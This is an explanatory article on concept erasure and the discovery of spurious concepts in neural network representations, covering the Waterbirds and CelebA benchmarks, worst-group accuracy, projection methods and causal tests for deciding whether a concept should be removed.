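# Removing spurious concepts from model representations to reduce bias

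## Spurious concepts and worst-group accuracy

Concept erasure methods edit a trained neural network's internal representation so that a classifier can no longer predict a chosen property of the input from it. Engineers use them on models that rely on features that happened to accompany the right answer in the training data, and sometimes to keep an attribute such as gender out of a decision. Much of the research uses Waterbirds, a dataset of composite bird photographs.

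Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto scenes from another. A classifier must label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over ocean or lake, and 95% of the landbirds appear in forest. A rule that uses only the background is therefore right on 95% of the training images, but wrong whenever a waterbird appears in forest or a landbird appears over water.

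The *main task* is to tell the two kinds of bird apart, and its label is y. The background is a *concept*, a property of an input that a person can name, and its label is a. It is a *spurious concept* because it predicts y in the training data but should not determine it, and because the correlation may change when the network is used. In the network, an *encoder* turns the image into a vector of numbers, the *representation* or embedding z, and a *head*, usually a single linear layer, computes the prediction from z. *Ordinary training*, which papers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts both parts to minimise the average loss over the training data.

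A *group* is the set of all examples that share one task label and one concept label, such as waterbirds on land. The *worst-group accuracy* of a classifier f is the lowest of its group accuracies:

$$\mathrm{WGA}(f)=\min_{(y,a)}\;P\big(f(x)=y \,\big|\, \text{task label } y,\ \text{concept label } a\big)$$

Sagawa and colleagues measured 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with ordinary training. The table assigns the 60.0% to the smallest group, and the accuracies for the other three groups are illustrative values that reproduce the measured average.

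| Group | Training images | Share | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.5% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 95% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 80% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 60% |
| Average, weighted by share | 4,795 | 100% | 97.3% |

If this classifier got every waterbird on land wrong, its average accuracy would fall by only 0.7 points. The average also depends on how the groups are weighted. Sagawa and colleagues weight them by their share of the training data, although their test set splits each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds. If the backgrounds were weighted equally for each kind of bird, this classifier's average would be about 87%.

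Baselines also differ considerably between papers. For ordinary training on Waterbirds, *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 57.3%, while *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports 73.8% on a regenerated version of the data. Sagawa and colleagues got 6.7% when they stopped training after one pass through the data. A method's reported gain is therefore hard to interpret without the baseline from the same experiment.

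### The recurring datasets

Four datasets come up again and again. The accuracies are those of Sagawa and colleagues for ordinary training.

- **Waterbirds**: bird type is the task and background the concept (average 97.3%, worst group 60.0%).
- **CelebA**: 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, with hair colour (blond or dark) as the task and gender as the concept. Blond men are the smallest group, at 1,387 (94.8% and 41.1%).
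- **MultiNLI**: 206,175 training pairs of sentences. The task is to say whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither, and the concept is the presence of a negation word such as "never" in the second, which often accompanies contradiction (82.5% and 65.7%).
- **Bias in Bios**: short online biographies, with the person's occupation as the task and gender as the concept.

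Waterbirds is easier to work with than most real problems because its creators could generate extra examples of the rare groups, which made its validation set far more balanced than its training set. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning a method on a skewed validation set would probably be harder and noisier.

### Why networks use a concept they do not need

The bird alone determines the label, so extra information in the background cannot fully explain why classifiers rely on it. Many accounts appeal to simplicity instead: gradient descent learns simple patterns before complicated ones, and an expanse of blue is simpler than a beak. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) showed that the failure can occur even when the spurious feature adds no information and is no simpler than the task features. The paper studied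 linear classifiers on tasks where a linear boundary on the task features predicts the label perfectly, while the spurious feature takes two values and is sometimes wrong. The classifiers still used the spurious feature, for reasons that are partly geometric and partly statistical.

The geometric part concerns the max-margin classifier, which is the linear classifier with the smallest weights that still puts every training example a fixed distance on the correct side. On digit and object images, Nagarajan and colleagues observed that separating more examples takes larger weights. Let w_all be the smallest weight vector that separates the whole training set by task features alone, and w_min the smallest that separates only the minority examples, whose background contradicts the label. Minority examples are few, so w_min is much shorter. The cheapest solution lets the background handle the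 majority and adds just enough weight on the task features to get the minority right. When the spurious feature takes the values +1 and −1, its weight w_sp obeys

$$1-2\sqrt{r}\;\le\; w_{sp}\;\le\;\frac{1}{r}-1,\qquad r=\frac{\lVert w_{min}\rVert}{\lVert w_{all}\rVert}$$

At r = 0.01, the spurious weight is at least 0.8. Flipping the background of an example with a margin of 1 therefore lowers its margin by at least 1.6, so the example is misclassified.

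The statistical part comes from gradient descent and appears even where the max-margin classifier would ignore the background. Early in training, all examples have roughly the same loss, so the first updates change the background's weight in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is the fraction of examples whose background agrees with the label. For Waterbirds, 2p − 1 is 0.9. Later updates shrink with the loss, and the background's contribution relative to the task features decays only like 1/ln t, where t is training time. To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues took a balanced image set and duplicated the majority images until the ratio was ten to one. Duplication doesn't change the geometry, but the resulting networks depended more on the spurious feature.

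*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) also attributes the problem to training's tendency towards max-margin solutions. In its experiments, the models used the shortcut to classify the majority of examples and overfitted the rest. Training loss fell to around 10⁻⁹, but the models still depended more on the shortcut than on a feature that perfectly predicted the label.

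In some settings, the simplicity of a spurious feature does reduce worst-group accuracy. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a two-layer network trained on a task where the label depends on whether two inputs differ, while a third input usually agrees with the label. They proved that the network learns the third input first, exponentially fast, and that the growth of this shortcut feature then suppresses the task feature. Their theorem covers the extreme case in which the minority, the examples where the third input disagrees with the label, shrinks towards zero as a share of the data. Accuracy then tends to 1 on the majority and 0 on the minority, even when there would be enough data to learn the task if the shortcut were absent.

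But a preference for simple features can also help. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares standard gradient descent with Muon, an optimiser that learns features more evenly, on digit images with a spurious pixel. Standard gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint and the digit was the dominant feature, but Muon did better once the pixel was bright.

### What the representation still contains

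Removing background information helps only if the network has also learned something about the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by testing their trained networks on images of birds against plain grey backgrounds. The network with 73.8% worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images reached 93.7% on the grey ones. A network trained without any minority examples went from 38.4% to 94%, only slightly below the 95.5% reached by a network trained only on grey backgrounds.

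These networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large general image collection, which may have supplied much of their knowledge of birds. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks without this pretraining. Each image had an easy digit on top, which was the spurious feature, and a harder picture below, which the network had to classify. When the digit matched the label in every training example, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A simple linear classifier could still identify the lower picture from the representation with high accuracy if it showed a digit or a garment, but not in the hardest task, which was telling cars from trucks.

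Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, also found on synthetic data that separate sets of neurons encoded the spurious and task features, and that the spurious features persisted after the network had fully learned the task. So representations usually hold both kinds of feature, but the assumption is weakest where the correlation is nearly perfect, which is also where people most want a remedy.

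### Linear subspaces and the basic procedure

Most erasure methods assume that a concept occupies a linear subspace of the representation, that is, a limited set of directions within the hundreds or thousands available. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) states this *linear subspace hypothesis* for gender, as the claim that some subspace fully contains the gender information, and notes that the idea extends to any concept. If V is a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning that subspace, an orthogonal projection removes it:

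$$z' = (I - VV^{\top})\,z$$

For example, a representation might be z = (2, 1), with a single concept direction v = (0.6, 0.8). The component of z along v is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and subtracting 2v from z leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. A projection's *kernel* consists of the directions it deletes, and its *range* consists of the directions in which its output lies.

The evidence for the linear subspace hypothesis is decent but narrow. Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, built a nonlinear version of an early debiasing method and concluded that a linear subspace already captured gender bias well, but they tested only that one concept, in word embeddings. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, caution that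 in image and text classifiers, training may have mixed the features together or dropped some. They add that a linear treatment can still be enough in practice, because a linear head on a two-class task cannot use nonlinear information about the concept.

Holstege and colleagues describe the procedure that most of these methods share:

1. Freeze the encoder and compute the representation of every example.
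2. Estimate where the concept lies, typically by training a linear classifier to predict a from z and taking its weights as a direction.
3. Transform every representation to remove that part.
4. Fit a new head on the transformed representations to predict y.

Step 2 requires the most care because a classifier for grass can succeed partly by detecting horns when most cows in the data stand on grass. Removing the classifier's direction from the representation then also removes some information about cows.

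Step 4 can also mislead, because refitting a head can raise worst-group accuracy without any erasure. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) found that the gain comes mainly from better group balance in the data used for refitting, and that it disappears when the balance matches that of the original training set. An erasure experiment therefore needs a control that refits the head in the same way on the untransformed representation.

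### Two aims that are easily confused

People may erase a concept to make it unreadable from the representation or to make predictions accurate for every group. Evaluators test unreadability with a *probe*, a classifier trained on the representation to predict the concept. *Leakage* is how well the probe still predicts the concept after erasure, and *linear guardedness* means that no linear classifier predicts it better than a constant guess. To check predictions across groups, evaluators measure worst-group accuracy on the main task.

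Success on either test does not imply success on the other. Replacing every representation with zeros makes the concept unreadable, but the head then gives every input the same answer, so worst-group accuracy falls to zero. Conversely, Kirichenko and colleagues improved worst-group accuracy by retraining only the head on group-balanced data. The encoder did not change, so a probe could read the background as well as before. Qiu and colleagues traced the improvement from such retraining mainly to smaller head weights on the spurious neurons. However, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that the method remained susceptible to spurious correlations on medical data.

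A formula from Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, makes the relation between the aims clearer. In the usual case, where the minority groups fare worst, their theorem gives the worst-group error as

$$E=\Phi\!\left(\tfrac12 S-\tfrac12 C\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. S is the distance between the average representations of one class on different backgrounds, multiplied by how closely the head's weights align with that difference. C is the corresponding product for different classes on the same background. Retraining the head lowers the alignment in S, whereas erasure lowers the distance. With made-up values S = 1 and C = 3 the error is 16%. Erasing the background perfectly brings it down to 7%, but an eraser that also halves C pushes it up to 23%, worse than doing nothing, although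 the background is now unreadable.

The right aim depends on the use. A company that provides representations to outside customers may need to make gender unreadable, since it cannot control what customers train on them. A hospital that wants diagnoses to stay accurate across scanners needs worst-group accuracy, and has no particular reason to care whether a probe can still identify the scanner. For worst-group accuracy, alternatives to erasure include *reweighting*, which changes how much each example or group counts in training, and *counterfactual augmentation*, which adds copies of examples in which only the concept differs.

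### History: word embeddings

Concept erasure began with word embeddings, fixed vectors that represent single words. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used existing 300-number vectors trained on Google News text. They took the differences between ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and found that one direction accounted for most of the variation among them. Their *neutralise* step removed this gender direction from words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse". Their *equalise* step then adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word was equally far from both. They measured a word's bias by its component along the gender direction, so the neutralised words had no bias left by that measure.

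Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that that measure missed much of the bias. They took the 1,000 words that were most biased before debiasing, half male and half female, and used k-means to sort their debiased vectors into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original gender association with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted the association of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%. After debiasing, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

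The clustering result suggests that this failure came from directions that Bolukbasi and colleagues had left in place, not from the linear subspace hypothesis. Two-cluster k-means divides the space along a flat boundary, so a linear rule was enough to recover most of the gender association from those directions.

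## Finding spurious concepts that nobody has labelled

Bolukbasi and colleagues knew in advance that they wanted to remove gender, but someone who inherits a trained classifier often has only inputs and task labels. In Waterbirds, the bird and the background both predict the label, so predictive power alone cannot separate the task from the spurious concept. Discovery methods therefore add an assumption about how a spurious concept behaves in a trained network. Some return a direction in the representation, which an eraser can use directly. Others estimate each example's group, and engineers can then find a direction by fitting a probe to these estimates in place of the true concept label a.

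### Errors of an ordinarily trained model

Because a model that relies on the background errs mostly on the minority groups, Just Train Twice, a method from 2021, treats the model's mistakes as a stand-in for those groups. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, give the loss for its second training run, where E is the set of training examples that the first model misclassified, ℓ is the loss on one example and λ is a weight that the user chooses:

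$$L=\lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(x,y)+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(x,y)$$

A network that fits every training example leaves E empty, so users tune the first run to make the model more biased.

Zhu and colleagues scored the error set on the Waterbirds training images. Recall was the share of the worst-performing group that the method flagged, and precision was the share of flagged images that belonged to that group. Just Train Twice reached 78.6% recall, which matches 44 of the 56 waterbirds on land, and 24.1% precision. The low precision is hard to interpret because landbirds on water are also a minority group but count as false alarms. A method that flagged exactly the 240 images in the two minority groups would have only 23% precision.

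### Projecting out the task

Zhu and colleagues' own method makes the first model more biased on purpose, by erasing the task instead of the concept. It uses CLIP, a pretrained model that places images and texts in one shared space. The rows of a matrix T hold the text embeddings of the class names, from prompts such as "a photo of a waterbird", and a projection deletes those directions from every image representation:

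$$\Pi = I - T^{\top}(TT^{\top})^{-1}T$$

A linear classifier then has to predict the bird from what is left, largely the background. Its correct and incorrect predictions split the images in each class into two pseudo-groups. A final head learns to predict the pseudo-groups, with a correction for their sizes. Adding the head's weights for the two pseudo-groups in each class gives an ordinary classifier.

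A result for linear regression explains why the projection exposes the groups. If γ is the weight on the spurious feature before the projection, its weight afterwards is

$$\gamma'=\gamma+\frac{r_s^{\top}r_o}{r_s^{\top}r_s}$$

Here r_s is the spurious feature and r_o is the contribution of the deleted task features, each after subtracting what the remaining features can explain. Suppose one task feature equals the label, the background agrees with it 95% of the time, and both take the values +1 and −1. The full model puts no weight on the background, but deleting the task feature raises that weight to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9.

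The argument holds only if the class-name directions represent the bird and not the background, which is doubtful for CLIP. When Zhu and colleagues classified Waterbirds using only the text embeddings, a larger CLIP network had just 26.5% accuracy on the worst group, so the embedding of "waterbird" probably points partly towards water.

The method found 80.4% of the waterbirds on land, one more image than Just Train Twice found. Its precision was 44.3%, which implies that it flagged about 100 images, compared with about 180 for Just Train Twice. If those counts cover both classes, the method flagged at most about 57 of the 184 landbirds on water. Its precision may therefore be higher partly because it missed many images in this other minority group.

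### Samples that lie nearer the wrong class

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, look at where examples lie in the representation. If the background dominates it, a waterbird on land lies closer to the average landbird than to the average waterbird. Li and colleagues compute the mean C of each class and then, for every example,

$$d(z)=\lVert z-C_y\rVert^2-\lVert z-C_q\rVert^2$$

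where q is the nearest other class. A positive value marks the example as a member of a minority group.

Their theorem covers a simple model in which the representation holds the background as Ba, the task feature as y, and noise. Both a and y are +1 or −1, and they agree with probability p. The sign of d separates the two backgrounds within each class when

$$(2p-1)\,B^2>1$$

So the background has to be stronger than the task feature. B must exceed 1.05 at the 95% agreement of Waterbirds and 1.41 at 75% agreement. With p = 0.95 and B = 2, a waterbird on land is at (−2, 1), ignoring noise. Its squared distance is 14.4 from the waterbird mean at (1.8, 1) and 4.0 from the landbird mean at (−1.8, −1), so the method flags it.

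The midpoint between the averages of a class's two halves then approximates what the class would look like without the correlation. Waterbirds on water average (2, 1) and waterbirds on land average (−2, 1), so their midpoint, (0, 1), contains no background. Li and colleagues learn a scale and an offset for each coordinate that move every example towards the midpoint of its class, which shrinks the background coordinates. They then fit a new head on equal samples of flagged and unflagged examples.

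The direct evidence that the method finds the right concept is thin. Li and colleagues show heat maps of the image regions that drive predictions. On Waterbirds, the focus moves from the background to the bird, but on CelebA it moves from the hair to the face, which is odd if the task is to recognise hair colour. The theorem also may not explain the Waterbirds result. Li and colleagues fitted the transformation on validation data, which for Waterbirds splits each kind of bird evenly between the backgrounds. If the class means came from the same data, the theorem's condition fails, because it cannot hold at p = 0.5.

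### Gradient probes on a concept decomposition

Flagged examples still leave a person to work out what they have in common. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, return directions together with image patches that illustrate them. Their method works on a frozen classifier and an audit set, a held-out collection with task labels only:

1. For each class, cut the images that the classifier assigns to it into patches.
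2. Factorise the patches' activations into a small number of concept vectors (ten on Waterbirds) with non-negative weights, so that each patch is a sum of concepts.
3. For each misclassified audit image, move the representation one step in the direction that lowers the loss, leaving the network unchanged.
4. Record which concepts the step switches on or off.

A waterbird that the classifier misses still contains a waterbird, so the missing evidence is more likely to be the sea. A landbird that the classifier calls a waterbird contains no waterbird, so something else, again probably the sea, caused the error. A spurious concept should therefore switch on when the step corrects a missed example (a false negative, FN) and off when it corrects a false alarm (a false positive, FP). The bias score averages the two net rates:

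$$S=\tfrac12\,(E_{FN}+E_{FP})$$

For example, if the sea concept switched on for 14 of 20 missed waterbirds and off for 6 of 10 false alarms, with no changes the other way, its score would be (0.7 + 0.6)/2 = 0.65. Vitry and colleagues treat any concept that scores above 0.55 as spurious.

They checked the Waterbirds scores against bird outlines. The patches that most activated the concepts above the threshold were, on average, more than 80% background pixels. On CelebA, the selected concepts matched the annotated concept, gender, only weakly. Their average correlation with gender was 0.16, compared with 0.12 for the other concepts, counting only statistically significant pairs. The patches showed hair shape, lips, eye make-up and dark backdrops, each of which carries a little information about gender.

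The threshold also produces false alarms. In digit classifiers trained on data where colour was unrelated to the label, the method still selected one or two concepts per model on average. Suppressing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% with one audit set and to 75.5% with another.

### Concept mining from a confident classifier

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, get their candidate concepts from an image generator. They train a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise step by step, together with an encoder that breaks each image into separate concept tokens. A linear classifier learns to predict the task label from the tokens. Within each class, the method keeps the examples that the classifier gets right with the most confidence and averages each token over them. The score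 of token k in class c is

$$r_{c,k}=\left|\langle \bar E_{c,k},\,\Delta W_k\rangle\right|$$

where Ē is the averaged token and ΔW is the difference between the classifier's weights for the two classes. Tokens that score near the top in both classes become the candidates, and a threshold on them gives every image a guessed concept label.

On the CelebA training set, Zhao and colleagues compared the guesses with the true gender labels:

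| Group | Training images | Gender guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 71,629 | 92.4% |
| Men, not blond | 66,874 | 79.7% |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 98.7% |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 50.3% |

Blond hair pushes the guess towards "woman" for both genders, so the mined concept appears to mix gender with the task. This harms the smallest group, blond men. About 690 of them are grouped with the blond women, where they make up only 3% of the images.

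### Worst-group accuracy and the contribution of discovery

The table shows worst-group accuracy for ordinary training and then for each method. The networks and baselines differ too much for a ranking.

| Method | Network | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice, in Li and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 72.6 → 86.7% | 47.2 → 81.1% |
| Li and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 72.6 → 91.1% | 47.2 → 84.3% |
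| Zhu and colleagues | CLIP ResNet-50, frozen | 7.9 → 84.3% | 11.9 → 91.1% |
| Vitry and colleagues | ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, frozen | 45.9 → 63.8% | 43.4 → 53.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues, mined labels only | ViT-B/16, frozen with learned prompts | 75.0 → 83.3% | 67.4 → 88.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues, full method | ViT-B/16, frozen with learned prompts | 75.0 → 90.8% | 67.4 → 91.8% |

Results on other datasets are more uneven. Li and colleagues improved from 57.1% to 79.5% on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or not, and from 31.2% to 70.2% on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, but only from 68.1% to 73.1% on MultiNLI. Zhu and colleagues improved from 75.4% to 90.8% on MetaShift, in which cats appear mostly indoors and dogs outdoors. They also reached 65.0% on Living-17, whose broad animal classes contain finer groups, and 76.8% on BAR, which shows six actions in their typical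 places. Zhao and colleagues' full method reached 82.2% on MetaShift, but with only mined labels it stayed at the baseline of about 72%. On Colored MNIST, where each digit usually has its own colour, Vitry and colleagues lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on the audit set. Their method had identified the colours well, but the colours were entangled with the digit shapes.

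Each method combines discovery with some form of repair, and ablations show how much the discovery matters. Without the projection, Zhu and colleagues got 81.6% on Waterbirds but only 70.0% on CelebA. With true group labels they got 86.8% and 91.5%, barely more than with inferred ones. Zhao and colleagues trained the same two-branch network on random, mined and true concept labels, and got 75.3%, 83.3% and 90.4% on Waterbirds, and 68.5%, 88.7% and 89.8% on CelebA. The mined labels closed about half of the gap between random and true labels on Waterbirds and nearly all of it on CelebA, even though half of the blond men had the wrong label. When Li and colleagues replaced their inferred groups with random ones, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 74.0%. Vitry and colleagues got no clear gain from suppressing random concepts.

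Few of these results were obtained without any concept labels. Zhao and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires concept labels for that data, and Zhu and colleagues did the same except on BAR. Li and colleagues used the last checkpoint and list Just Train Twice as needing no concept labels, but Vitry and colleagues list it as using them for validation. Their own method used none at run time, but they set its threshold by looking at the true backgrounds and colours.

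### Whether easily learned concepts are spurious

Zhao and colleagues assume that a classifier trained on biased data relies on cues that are easy to learn, and that those cues are probably spurious. Their score measures only how much a token contributes to predicting the label. A token for hair colour would also score highly on CelebA, so the method depends on the classifier relying more on gender than on hair colour.

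Li and colleagues object that whether an easily learned feature is spurious depends on the task. In Colored MNIST, colour is easier to learn than shape. If the task changes from naming the digit to naming the colour, a method that removes the easy feature ruins the classifier. They also swapped the roles in CelebA, making gender the task and hair colour the concept. Ordinary training then reached 90.6% worst-group accuracy, compared with 47.2% when hair colour was the task. Gender is evidently easier to learn than hair colour in both tasks, but it is spurious in only one. Their own method raised worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 92.4% and lowered average accuracy from 98.6% to 95.8%, which is modest support because there was little to improve.

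The converse assumption, that spurious concepts are easy to learn, is also unreliable. Nagarajan and colleagues showed that classifiers use spurious features even when these are no simpler than the task features. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not work when the spurious feature is weak.

Errors and distances to class means work better on the swapped task because they depend on conflict with the label. A feature that always agrees with the label never pulls an example towards the wrong class, however easy it is to learn. But these signals are only useful if the data contains exceptions. If every waterbird in the data is over water, they cannot separate the bird from the background. They also cannot distinguish a mislabelled image from a real exception. Discovery can therefore only produce candidates, and each named concept still needs causal tests.

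### Self-descriptions in place of attribute labels

Sometimes an organisation knows which attributes worry it but has no labels for them, for instance because privacy law forbids collecting them. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, use text that people have written about themselves instead. Their method, H-SAL, adapts an earlier eraser called SAL, which removes the directions of the representation that covary most with an attribute label. H-SAL replaces the label with h, a language model's embedding of the person's profile:

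$$\Omega=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i h_i^{\top},\qquad z'=(I-U_kU_k^{\top})\,z$$

A singular value decomposition of Ω gives the columns of U_k, which are the k directions in the representation that covary most strongly with the profiles. Removing these directions together can cover several attributes at once.

H-SAL works only if the profile contains the same information about the attribute as the representation does. If the representation is the sum of an attribute part and a profile part that are independent of each other, H-SAL deletes the profile part and leaves the attribute part untouched. For standardised variables, Shao and colleagues derive a lower bound on the correlation between the first deleted direction and the attribute. The bound is 0.62 if the representation and the attribute each correlate with the profile at 0.9 and both correlations involve the same aspect of the profile.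 It drops to zero if both correlations are 0.7.

Shao and colleagues tested H-SAL on four Stack Exchange question-and-answer communities, where the task was to predict whether readers had found an answer helpful. They measured the gap in true positive rates between groups of users, rather than worst-group accuracy, and averaged the results over three language models. With StackOverflow users grouped by country, H-SAL reduced the gap from 11.5 to 2.0 points, compared with 3.4 for SAL with true labels, but task accuracy fell from 67.4% to 65.1%. With users of the English community grouped by level of engagement, H-SAL reduced the gap only from 9.6 to 6.5 points, while SAL reduced it to 3.6.

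Part of H-SAL's advantage comes from removing more directions. It deleted 50 in the main experiments, while SAL deleted only as many as its labels define. When H-SAL deleted only five, it did worse than SAL on reputation and engagement in all four communities.

The overlap condition doesn't explain every success either. In the English community, using profiles to predict which of five clusters a user's display name belonged to was 22% to 26% accurate, while always guessing the largest cluster would have been 28% accurate on the test examples. H-SAL still cut the gap for display names from 9.9 to 6.2 points. Removing 50 random directions cut it to 8.4, and the uncertainty ranges for the original gap and the H-SAL result overlap widely.

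### Sparse autoencoders for listing candidates

A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that rewrites a representation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In a common version, the encoder computes a score for every feature and keeps only the K largest, and the decoder rebuilds the representation from them:

$$s=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}(z-b_{pre})+b_{enc})\big),\qquad \hat z=W_{dec}\,s+b_{dec}$$

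Training minimises the squared error between ẑ and z. The dictionary can have more features than the representation has dimensions, but each input uses only a few of them. In practice, many features each respond to a single concept. To name a feature, researchers show a language model some texts that activate it strongly and some that do not, and ask what the first set has in common. They can check the name by having a model mark the concept in new texts and comparing the marks with the feature's values.

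Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that these networks are better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. They call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have specified it beforehand, even if it is familiar once found. They base their case against using autoencoders on known concepts on two large evaluations. In one, classifiers on autoencoder features did no better than classifiers on the original representation across 113 text classification tasks, even with scarce data or noisy labels. In the other, prompting and fine-tuning steered a language model towards 500 chosen concepts better than autoencoder features did. They point out that a reconstruction can't contain more information than the original, so using one offers no advantage when probing for a known concept. They add that newer results on known concepts are more favourable to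 autoencoders.

The dictionary can list candidate concepts, which no probe can do. One of their examples is a search of news headlines for concepts that predict how many readers engage with them. An engineer can search in the same way for features that predict a task label, then read their descriptions. The list will contain task concepts as well as spurious ones, so a person still has to sort it. This is slower than using an automatic score, but it avoids assuming that the strongest or easiest feature is the spurious one.

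### Concepts that discovery misses

Discovery works best on concepts that are frequent, easy to learn, separable from the task and easy to name. Even within one concept, more frequent forms are found more reliably. Vitry and colleagues regularly recovered dense vegetation and open water from Waterbirds classifiers, but autumn foliage appeared in about half of their runs and coastline in about a fifth. An audit set cannot reveal a cue it has no examples of. An accurate classifier may also make too few errors to score the concepts, in which case Vitry and colleagues suggest using deliberately difficult test images.

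Concepts that are spread over the input or mixed with the task are harder to find. Gender in CelebA has no single location in the face, so a method that cuts images into patches finds lips and hairlines rather than gender itself.

A network can also use the absence of a concept. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as encoding an absence when adding the concept lowers its activation. A classifier might recognise an Irish setter partly because the picture lacks the snout of another breed. Such a neuron needs only a negative connection from a detector for that snout and a positive input from elsewhere. Most discovery tools look for what strongly activating inputs have in common, but for a neuron that encodes an absence, these inputs share only the lack of something. Hesse and colleagues therefore also search for the inputs that activate a neuron least,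 and examine the evidence for a class on images of other classes.

A failure on Colored MNIST may be related. Vitry and colleagues' classifiers had learned a typical colour for every digit, including grey for nine, but the method did not find a grey concept for nine in any run, with any audit set. Vitry and colleagues suspect that grey is the network's default and that the network barely encodes it.

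## Deciding whether a concept should be removed

A discovery method returns concepts that predict the label, and the classifier should use some of them. Erasure helps if a concept's link to the label is an accident of the training data, but hurts if the label really depends on the concept. The training data can look the same in both cases.

### Why a correlation is not enough

Suppose a concept and a label each take the values 0 and 1 equally often, and agree in 90% of examples. If the concept causes the label, switching the concept from 0 to 1 raises the probability of label 1 from 10% to 90%, an effect of 0.8. If an unrecorded third factor causes both, switching the concept has no effect on the label. Both explanations predict the same data, so a larger dataset would not show which is correct.

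Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, used a toy grammar for short reviews to show that a word can correlate with sentiment without affecting it, or affect sentiment without correlating with it. In one setting, reviewers mostly like pizza and dislike sushi. If 45% of all reviews praise pizza and 5% criticise it, 90% of the reviews that mention pizza are positive, but changing the dish doesn't change the sentiment. In another setting, half of the positive reviews negate a negative adjective ("wasn't disappointing") and half of the negative reviews negate a positive one. Neither the verb nor the adjective predicts the sentiment by itself, but changing either one flips it. Eisenstein concluded that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without domain knowledge.

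In medical imaging, Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, describe three ways in which a patient attribute can become correlated with a diagnosis:

- **Presentation**: the disease looks different across groups, for example because referral policies send patients for ultrasound at different stages.
- **Prevalence**: the disease is more common in one group, for example because of unequal access to healthcare.
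- **Annotation**: the labelling differs, for example because a language model extracts diagnoses less accurately from reports in some languages.

A disease's prevalence and presentation can also differ between groups for physiological reasons, and a diagnostic model should probably use those differences. A domain expert has to judge each causal path.

The decision also depends on the data the model will see in deployment. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, call removal *effective* if it deletes information that ordinary training would have encoded, and *harmless* if the remaining representation predicts the label as well as the full input does. An ideal classifier encodes a concept only if the concept adds information about the label beyond what the disease features provide. Removal can therefore be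 both effective and harmless only if the concept adds such information in the training data but not in deployment. This is impossible if the two datasets have the same distribution, so removing a concept assumes that its correlation with the label will change.

This proof applies to an ideal classifier with unlimited data. Nagarajan and colleagues showed that real networks also use features that add no information, and the theorem doesn't rule out that preventing this would help.

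### Evidence from edits and environments

The most direct evidence comes from changing the concept in an input, keeping everything else fixed, and checking whether the correct label changes. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), which builds a benchmark of spurious correlations in the memory of AI agents, requires the correlation to vanish both after adjusting for the suspected common cause and when the experimenters hold that cause fixed. The second test is necessary because adjustment alone cannot rule out every other explanation.

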